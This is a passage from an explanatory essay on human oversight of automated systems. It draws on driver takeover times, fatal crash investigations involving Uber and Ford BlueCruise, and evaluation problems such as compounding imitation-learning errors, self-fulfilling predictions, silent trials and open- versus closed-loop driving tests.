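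It is less clear that planted cases make people more vigilant. In a similar situation observed by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after the agent's code visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If the effect does fade that fast, employers would need to plant errors constantly, which would add to the number of prompts.

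The effect of telling people what they missed may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They made additional checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Some of the improvement could be due to practice, because no group went without the feedback. Regular feedback would require employers to keep records of what each reviewer missed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to judge staff rather than to decide when they need a break.

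## Watching a machine that acts, and taking over from it

Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer actions individually and more often watch the agent and interrupt it. Drivers oversee partly automated cars in much the same way, but may have only a few seconds to take over. In that time they must notice a hazard, understand it, and choose and begin a response, and the car then needs time to brake or change lanes. If this takes longer than the hazard allows, the driver can't avoid the hazard despite having the authority to take over.

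### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time is the time between an alert or a visible hazard and the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

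A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second. Suppose it is steering itself towards a stationary lorry, and the driver responds after 2.72 seconds by braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = speed × takeover time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The car travels 85 metres before the driver acts and another 70 metres while braking, or 155 metres in all. The driver therefore needs about five seconds' notice.

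Other activities lengthen the response. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates takeover times in an urgent situation, with an audible alert and no other traffic to consider:

| What the driver is doing | Average takeover time | Distance to stop from 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No visual task | 1.95 seconds | 131 metres |
| A visual task, hands free | 2.15 seconds | 137 metres |
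| A visual task on a handheld device | 2.71 seconds | 155 metres |

In experiments that compared conditions directly, holding a device added even more time, 1.33 seconds on average. Moving the hands back to the wheel seems to take longer than seeing and understanding the alert. Closing the eyes added 1.19 seconds, although only a few studies tested this.

These averages probably make drivers look safer than they are. A driver with a phone who takes twice the average time needs about 240 metres to stop, and crashes are more likely to involve drivers who respond slowly than average ones. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Many studies tested people repeatedly, and participants were about a second faster the second time they took over. A driver on the road, however, may face a first emergency after months of uneventful use.

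Nearly all the studies used simulators, and people on real roads may respond faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported, but those drivers may have been expecting trouble. A fast response can also be a bad one, because people with little time tend to brake or steer too sharply.

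### Three ways to divide the driving

How much of this time a driver gets depends on who is supposed to spot the problem:

| Arrangement | What the person does | What must happen when the machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision (Level 2) | Watches the road all the time | The driver notices and responds in time |
| Response on request (Level 3) | May look away, but takes over after an alert | The machine recognises the problem early, and the driver responds in time |
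| No driver needed (Level 4) | Rides as a passenger, or is not there | The machine gets itself to a safe stop |

When a driver switches on a driving feature that requires constant supervision, the machine takes over perceiving, deciding and steering all at once. The driver's attention can fade over the next two hours, so their control can weaken even though they hand over nothing more.

Studies on real roads suggest that it does. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, describes two of them. In one, all three groups of drivers were more distracted when using a Volvo system that steered and controlled speed. The other followed 14 newcomers to partial automation for a month in a Tesla that checked their attention only through force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without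 looking at the road.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

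| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched between "unknown object" and "vehicle", then chose "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for a second | Looked up about a second before impact |
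| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still doing about 39 mph | Began to steer |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to respond to real emergencies, but the car did not alert her during that second.

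The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Taking over typically takes about two seconds, so some attentive operators might still have been too late to stop, but braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

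Uber had made her job harder. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a long run of successful trips can make the next failure harder to catch. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, most of them minor. In one, an operator took control to avoid a head-on collision, so supervision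 did sometimes work.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

Customers have since had fatal crashes while supervising production cars. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two from early 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera checks where they are looking.

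In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stopped cars at 72 mph and killed their drivers. In both crashes, the Ford did not brake on its own, and its driver did not brake or steer.

Above 65 mph, the Fords' adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for stationary vehicles. Ford did this because sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car at long range, and sudden needless braking endangers the traffic behind. The separate emergency braking system stayed on, but Ford would not have expected it to respond reliably in these conditions, so the cars depended most on these drivers when they had the least time to react. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

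The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 12 seconds. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car alerted him twice, the second time eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead. With the average takeover time and the braking rate from the earlier example, he would have needed about 170 metres to stop.

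The alert therefore came early enough, but it only prompted him to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less each. That may be too short to tell a stopped car from a moving one at night, especially for someone who does not expect a stopped car. In an experiment cited by the NTSB, people who saw brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

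Some drivers may stop paying attention because they misunderstand the technology. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports on an IIHS survey in which regular users didn't understand their systems' limits well. But the NTSB found evidence that the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise, so he seems to have stopped watching despite knowing that he was supposed to.

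The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation. The driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The stopped cars were in view for about five seconds, and would have been for almost eight if she had been driving at the 45 mph limit. She might have crashed without BlueCruise too, but it let her keep going at that speed, probably with her hands on a phone.

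### What driver monitoring can detect

BlueCruise's camera classified the San Antonio driver as attentive in the last five seconds. The system counted drivers as distracted only if they looked away for five straight seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for more than 95% of a journey without getting an alert.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield. Investigators put a test driver in the same position with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

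Both failures are at least partly fixable. The tests used by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, set stricter requirements for a top rating:

| | BlueCruise in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Detection after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Forward look that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
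| Phone near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

The stricter rule on repeated looks would probably have caught the San Antonio driver, unless he looked at the road for at least two seconds between his longer distractions. Since July 2026, the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars. The United States has no equivalent standard, though the NTSB recommended one in March 2026.

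A system with a good rating may still miss distraction on the road. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, none of 14 systems met all the requirements for detecting inattentive drivers, but Ford's came very close. The tests covered a blocked camera, a hidden face and a driver looking down, but not a driver who kept glancing up for a fraction of a second.

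Better cameras may also miss a driver who is daydreaming while looking straight ahead. Students in the Berlin experiment similarly opened the right readings but didn't notice that the diagnosis was wrong. Some carmakers try to keep drivers involved by letting them steer within the lane without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compares survey responses from owners of such systems, including BlueCruise, with those from owners of systems that stop steering when the driver steers. But the survey can't show whether letting drivers steer helps them respond faster in an emergency, and neither driver in the 2024 crashes was steering.

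### Whether partial automation changes crash rates

Distraction might matter less if the machine prevented more crashes than inattentive drivers caused. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it does. One of its studies compared police-reported crashes in 17 states for Nissan Rogues with different equipment:

| Equipment | Rear-end crashes, compared with Rogues without crash-avoidance features |
|---|---|
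| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| Partial automation | 62% lower |

The cars with partial automation had about 17% fewer rear-end crashes than those with only adaptive cruise control and the emergency features. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation, as on motorways. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. IIHS concluded that something other than the automation probably explained the result. For BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car leaves its lane.

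The same figures provide no clear evidence that partial automation causes more crashes. This partly supports the view that supervised drivers do well enough, but the studies could easily have missed a modest effect because the researchers did not know whether the feature was on during a crash. If drivers used it for 10% of their mileage and it raised their risk by 20% while it was on, the overall crash rate would rise by only 2%. The cars were also from 2013 to 2019, so most current hands-free systems are newer.

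### When drivers respond only to alerts

Carmakers can avoid relying on drivers' constant attention by letting them look away until the car alerts them to take over. Ford plans to offer its first system of this kind in 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

When such a car reaches a situation it can't handle, it sounds an alert and starts a fallback action such as slowing down. The driver then has to stop what they were doing, work out what is happening and take control. Liang and colleagues define the "takeover buffer" as the time the car allows minus the time the driver needs. If the buffer is negative, the driver can't take over in time.

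Earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues judged anything under seven seconds of notice too short for a fully distracted driver, and ten seconds adequate. A car at 70 mph travels 313 metres in ten seconds. Giving that much notice is easy if the car is approaching the end of its mapped route, but much harder if there is a stopped vehicle in the lane, because sensors make more mistakes at long range. Liang and colleagues also warn that drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

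Alerts do help people who get them in time. They shortened average takeover times by 0.58 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates them with a 64.7% reduction. But an alert is no use if the machine does not recognise that it is failing. For this arrangement:

catch rate = share of failures the machine recognises in time × share of those that the driver then handles

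If the machine detects 90% of its dangerous failures and drivers handle 95% of the alerts, drivers catch about 86% of the failures. Even perfect drivers could not catch more than 90%, because without an alert they have no reason to look up.

The crashes in Tempe and Philadelphia show how late a car can recognise a hazard. Uber's car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. In Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the Ford identified a stationary vehicle from its combined radar and camera data only in the last 0.4 seconds. Neither car was designed to let its driver look away, and a car that was would need better sensors and software. But Uber's car had a laser scanner as well as radar and cameras, and it still failed because it misinterpreted what it detected.

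A person who is watching may notice something the machine has misinterpreted. Letting drivers look away removes that independent check and relies instead on the machine to monitor itself, which it can do without lapses from boredom. This makes sense if the machine detects its own failures more reliably than drivers keep watch, and if it fails no more often than a machine that drivers have to watch.

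### What remote staff can do

A car that needs no driver can still get help from people in a control centre. The SAE standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information or advice while it keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which a person operates it from a distance.

Remote assistance suits problems that can wait. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, the car can stop and send a remote worker a request to cross the centre line. The worker looks at the camera images and answers, and the car checks that the way is clear before it moves. A 30-second delay may annoy passengers and other drivers, but it doesn't put anyone in immediate danger if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

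Remote staff can't be expected to prevent a sudden collision. People already sitting in the driver's seat need an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, and a car at 30 mph travels about 36 metres in that time. A remote worker may be busy with another car, sees the scene through cameras after a network delay, and has to work out where the car is and what it was trying to do. If the Tempe car had been empty and had called for help when it sounded its alert, the remote worker would have had 0.2 seconds to prevent the crash.

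The number of cars per worker also matters when many cars need help at once. If each of 40 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, one worker is busy for only 20 minutes an hour. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 40 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost 20 minutes. A driverless car must therefore stay safe while it waits, and recognise when it should ask.

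### Should developers skip constant supervision?

Some developers have concluded that they should not sell cars that customers must constantly supervise. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, dropped a supervised motorway feature after employees testing it stopped paying attention. Research supports these developers' doubts about human attention. After reviewing studies from several industries, the NTSB called people "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Drivers may watch the automation even less as it improves.

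Developers who skip this stage for customers usually still need it for testing, since someone has to supervise prototypes on public roads. The operator in Tempe was a trained employee doing that job. But a company can make supervision safer in testing than on a customer's commute. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring the operators' attention in real time.

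Supporters of supervised driving can reply that removing the driver too early is worse than keeping an imperfect one. An attentive driver could have prevented the crashes in Tempe and San Antonio, whereas either car's collision-detection system would have alerted the driver too late or not at all. Cameras can also keep drivers attentive better than they did in 2024, and emergency braking adds a second layer of protection if drivers cannot switch it off.

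Constant supervision is hard to defend as a safety measure on present evidence, because it requires people to do something they do badly and has not clearly reduced crashes. It is easier to defend as a convenience, if the car monitors the driver strictly and limits its speed to what its sensors can handle. Removing supervision is the better choice only if the car can detect its own failures and stop safely without help. Until a developer can show this, removing the driver's supervision would leave the car without even an unreliable supervisor.

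Comparing crash rates with the system on and off, in the same models and on the same roads, would show whether strictly monitored drivers do well enough. American data don't yet allow that comparison. Federal rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB recommended in 2026 that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record its use and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

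## Why a safety record from one stage can mislead about the next

Even complete crash records from supervised cars would not show how safe those cars would be without drivers. The records contain only the errors that the driver failed to catch. If the machine makes *e* dangerous errors per hour and the driver catches a share *c* of them, then:

harm observed per hour = e × (1 − c)

Very different cars can therefore have the same record:

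| | Dangerous errors | Catch rate | Harm with a driver | Harm without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone car, attentive driver | 1 per 1,000 hours | 99% | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Reliable car, inattentive driver | 1 per 50,000 hours | 50% | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per 50,000 hours |

Without drivers, the error-prone car would do 50 times as much harm as the reliable one. More supervised driving would make the figure of 1 per 100,000 hours more precise, but would not separate the car's contribution from the driver's.

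The catch rate can also fall as the machine improves, because people are worse at spotting rare failures. If an update halved the error-prone car's errors but its driver's catch rate fell from 99% to 98%, the harm would stay the same.

### What logs of interventions can recover

A carmaker can learn more by recording each time a driver takes over. If every takeover prevented harm, then:

e = interventions per hour + harms per hour

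c = interventions / (interventions + harms)

Over a million hours, the error-prone car would have 990 interventions and 10 harms, while the reliable car would have 10 of each. But drivers also take over when the car would have handled the situation safely. If the reliable car's drivers did so another 980 times, both cars would log 990 interventions and 10 harms.

To identify needless takeovers, engineers have to estimate what would have happened without them. They can replay the scene in a simulator, but recorded traffic does not react to what the simulated car does. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a widely used driving dataset and simulator, warns that recorded vehicles can drive into the simulated car. Engineers could then count a takeover as necessary when the other driver would have braked.

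Early takeovers can also hide later failures. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which an expert program took over from a driving model. In one set of runs it took over only after a violation such as a collision, and in another it took over beforehand. The paper keeps the two sets separate because an early takeover changes what the model encounters next and may prevent failures it would otherwise have had. On a real road, a driver can't wait for a crash to see whether the model would have caused one. Logs also leave out uncaught errors that happened to do no harm, such as drifting into an empty lane.

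Courts have a similar problem, but a randomized trial shows how much a record can still reveal. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a tool recommended either cash bail or release without payment. The judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases but made the decision in every case.

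In the 948 cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it 232 times. In 162 of these, the tool recommended bail but the judge did not require it, so the defendant's later behaviour showed whether the judge had been right. In the other 70, the judge required bail against the tool's advice, and nobody can know what those defendants would have done without bail.

Because some outcomes are missing, researchers can calculate only a range for how the tool would have performed alone. In this trial, that range was enough to conclude that the tool alone would have misclassified significantly more defendants than the judge did, both for missed court dates and for new violent crimes. Removing the judge because the tool had a good record under supervision would have made decisions worse.

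### How small errors compound

A machine that acts changes the situations it has to handle. While a person steers, the software sees the road from positions a competent driver chose. Once the software steers, a small mistake can put the car at an unfamiliar angle, where another mistake is more likely.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a system chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert reaches, and each bad step adds a loss of at most 1. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected extra loss over T steps would be at most Tε. Because mistakes do affect later steps, the extra loss can grow in proportion to T²ε.

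With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. The larger number is an upper limit, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple case that explains the extra factor of T. Imagine a system that never recovers from its first mistake. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the system then gets that step and all later ones wrong. The expected number of bad steps is:

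Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T

For the same values of T and ε, this comes to about 4.9, or 49 times the simple estimate. About 90% of runs have no mistakes, and the rest average 51 bad steps each. Doubling T doubles Tε but quadruples T²ε, so the gap widens on longer tasks, and a good record on short tasks is weak evidence about long ones.

Most mistakes are easier to recover from than this. A car that drifts in its lane can usually steer back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines *u* as the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uTε*, provided that *ε* is the error rate in situations the system itself gets into. If *u* is 5, the limit in this example falls from 10 to 0.5.

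The training method DAgger aims to reduce a system's errors in situations an expert would never have reached. The system first learns from the expert's own runs. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. Developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the system and repeat the process, so the system learns how to get back on course.

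This works only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. If a single mistake sends a car over a cliff, knowing the right steering angle afterwards doesn't help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert while acting.

Zhong and colleagues found that SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, often got into near-collisions when it drove, but its training data contained few of them. Training it on those situations raised its score on long simulated routes from 22 to 44 out of 100.

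### When accurate predictions lead to worse decisions

A system that only makes predictions can cause harm through the decisions people base on them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that uses tumour growth to predict which patients will live another six months, and then treats only those patients.

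Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it helped most. The table uses made-up survival rates and equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Treatment based on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
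| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model appears more accurate here only because patients it predicted would die no longer received a treatment that would have saved some of them.

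A helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose software identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them an effective drug. Fewer of them have heart attacks, so the predictions become less accurate. If the hospital withdrew the software for that reason, its patients would lose the benefit.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive. They prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because outcomes don't change. Their proofs cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. That case is still enough to show that accuracy alone can't justify letting a prediction determine treatment.

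### What silent trials leave out

In a silent trial, software runs on real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. This is a good way to find technical problems. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting a kidney blockage in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the blockage and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

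But a silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the software. In the trial described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's findings. This protected patients from automation bias but also prevented the trial from measuring that bias. A silent trial also cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed the software. If the software recommended surgery but the patient received drugs, the hospital learns only how the patient did on the drugs.

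Researchers can sometimes estimate the missing results by reweighting past decisions. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the standard formula:

estimated result = average of [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × r

For each past case x, a is the action someone took and r is the result. μ is the probability that the people deciding at the time would take that action in such a case, and π is the probability that the new system would. Actions that the new system would take more often than people did count for more.

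Suppose doctors gave a drug to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and 160 of the 200 recovered. A new system would give it to all 1,000. Each treated patient gets a weight of 5, because the doctors treated one in five, and each untreated patient gets zero. The estimated recovery rate under the new system is 5 × 160 / 1,000, or 80%. The estimate is reliable only if the doctors did not choose patients who were likely to recover anyway.

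If the doctors never prescribed the drug, all the weights are zero and so is the estimate, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out. The zero reflects a lack of data, and the drug might work very well. Reweighting therefore requires what *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls full support, meaning that past decision-makers had some chance of taking every action the new system might take.

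Estimates are also unreliable for actions that people rarely took. If only one of 1,000 patients received the drug, the estimate would depend entirely on that person. Long sequences of decisions are even harder to evaluate. If a system has to make 20 decisions, and people would have made the same choice as the system half the time at each step, only about one past sequence in a million would match all 20 of the system's choices.

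Oversight makes a safety record more misleading about the next stage. If supervisors block every action of a certain kind, the record contains no results for those actions, which the machine would become free to take once the supervisors were gone.

### Open-loop and closed-loop driving tests

Researchers can measure the gap between proposing and acting by testing the same driving software in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare its plans with a recorded drive. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator and has to respond to the results of its own actions.

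Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and compared their steering errors on recorded drives with the share of simulated trips they completed. Among the better half of the models, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included side cameras, which showed views from off the expert's path. Two models had similar errors on recorded data, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial.

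Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, even found a trade-off between the two kinds of score. Both run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple driving rules | 38 | 77 |
| Network trained to predict human driving | 86 | 54 |
| Improved rules | 42 | 92 |
| Improved rules, with a network adjusting the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |

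In the last planner, the network changed only the part of the plan after the first two seconds, while the car's controller used only those two seconds. The change doubled the open-loop score without affecting how the car drove. However, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the rule-based planners may have had an unfair advantage in the comparison because the simulated traffic followed similar rules.

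Codevilla and colleagues' improved measures were less useful on harder routes in a larger study, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025). Across 82 models, two of these measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with closed-loop driving scores. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69.

Newer open-loop tests check whether a plan would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight systems on one such test, NAVSIM. The systems' NAVSIM rankings correlated well with their closed-loop rankings (0.90), but the correlation for the collision part of the score was only 0.45. One system had the best safety scores on NAVSIM but came fifth in closed-loop driving, where it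 lost points for going too slowly. Eight systems are too few for much confidence in the exact figures.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, also supports open-loop testing. As Waymo used more computing power to train models of the same family, closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve to open-loop errors. Open-loop scores may therefore be a good guide to whether a new version of a system is better than the last.

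A test that ranks systems well can greatly overstate how well they drive. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns. Working from recorded images, four models produced acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of turns. When the same models drove in closed-loop simulators, they completed only 9% to 68%, even under a more lenient pass rule. Replays of human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time, so the simulated turns were possible.

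The failures fit the theory of compounding errors. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed too far from the human path on 2% to 3% of images when it started from positions a human driver had reached, but on 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself. In some tests, turning the car by four degrees as it entered a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had previously passed.

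Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model not designed for such turns. Its pass rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on recorded human driving, and to 76% after it also practised in the simulator. Leaving out the examples from its own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across three simulators. Training on artificial mistakes was less useful. After further training in which the researchers pushed the car off course, the model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version without that training. It got no better at turns it drove by itself.

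Closed-loop results don't always transfer from one simulator to another either. One model passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another. Models averaged 64% in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting results, and 36% in the others. A developer who has moved from recorded data to simulation still has to show that the result doesn't depend on the simulator.

### What does carry over

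Some measurements remain valid when a machine takes on more authority. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in night-time images from a particular camera, it should miss about 2% whether it warns the driver or applies the brakes. Codevilla and colleagues note that engineers can test separate perception components on recorded data in this way. This is much harder with a single network that turns images directly into steering.

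The conditions have to stay the same, though. A car that drives closer to parked vans than a person would may see pedestrians later and from different angles, so its miss rate could rise. The measurement must also exclude human help. If staff corrected the detector's output before anyone scored it, the 2% would measure the staff and the detector together.

Bad results often carry over to the next stage more reliably than good ones. A detector that misses pedestrians when it only gives warnings will still miss them when it controls the brakes. But a poor match with human behaviour is not necessarily a bad result, as the rule-based planners show.

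Evidence about a whole system applies best to the next stage when it was gathered under the arrangement the company intends to use there. Records of driverless cars measure *e* without a driver's help, and tests of language models as agents cover actions that tests of their answers do not.

The same error rate can matter much more at the next stage. A false alarm every few hours is a nuisance if the car only beeps, but dangerous if the car brakes hard each time. For this reason, Uber and Ford restricted automatic braking and relied on drivers instead.

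## Safety evidence for driverless cars and for AI in aircraft

A company can't measure how safely its cars drive on public roads without human drivers until it removes the drivers. It therefore has to base the decision to remove them on weaker evidence, such as supervised driving and simulation. American car companies largely make this decision themselves, and regulators investigate afterwards. Aircraft makers in Europe need a regulator's approval first, and the evidence they must supply depends on what the AI does and how much harm its failure could cause.

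### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road. They started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *r* of a death. The chance of driving N miles without one is (1 − r)^N. If a driverless car were only as safe as the average human driver, *r* would be 0.0000000109. A company can be 95% confident that its car is at least that safe once an average driver would have only a 5% chance of matching its clean record:

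(1 − r)^N = 0.05

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

A car twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of passing a test that required 275 million miles without a death. Other comparisons could take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before its release.

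Developers therefore also count less serious crashes, which are far more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, estimated from the same research that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A hundred cars could cover that in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. But the mix of minor and fatal crashes may differ between machines and human drivers. For example, a car that brakes too readily might often be hit from behind without anyone being killed, and one that almost never crashes might occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

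Simulators and staged scenarios let engineers create rare dangers on demand, such as a child running out from behind a van. They are the only practical way to test many such situations before release. But simulation results depend on how realistic the simulator is, and driving models that did well in one simulator have done badly in another.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo normally tests its cars with a specialist in the driver's seat, then offers driverless rides to employees, and later opens the service to the public. It repeats some of these steps when conditions change. In July 2026, Waymo was driving its new Hyundai cars with specialists aboard and preparing to start driverless operations in four more cities, initially for employees.

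Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases software for driverless use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests compare the software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, which is a harder standard than the average driver. Waymo (2023) cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles.

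Its driverless record is now much longer. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
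| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

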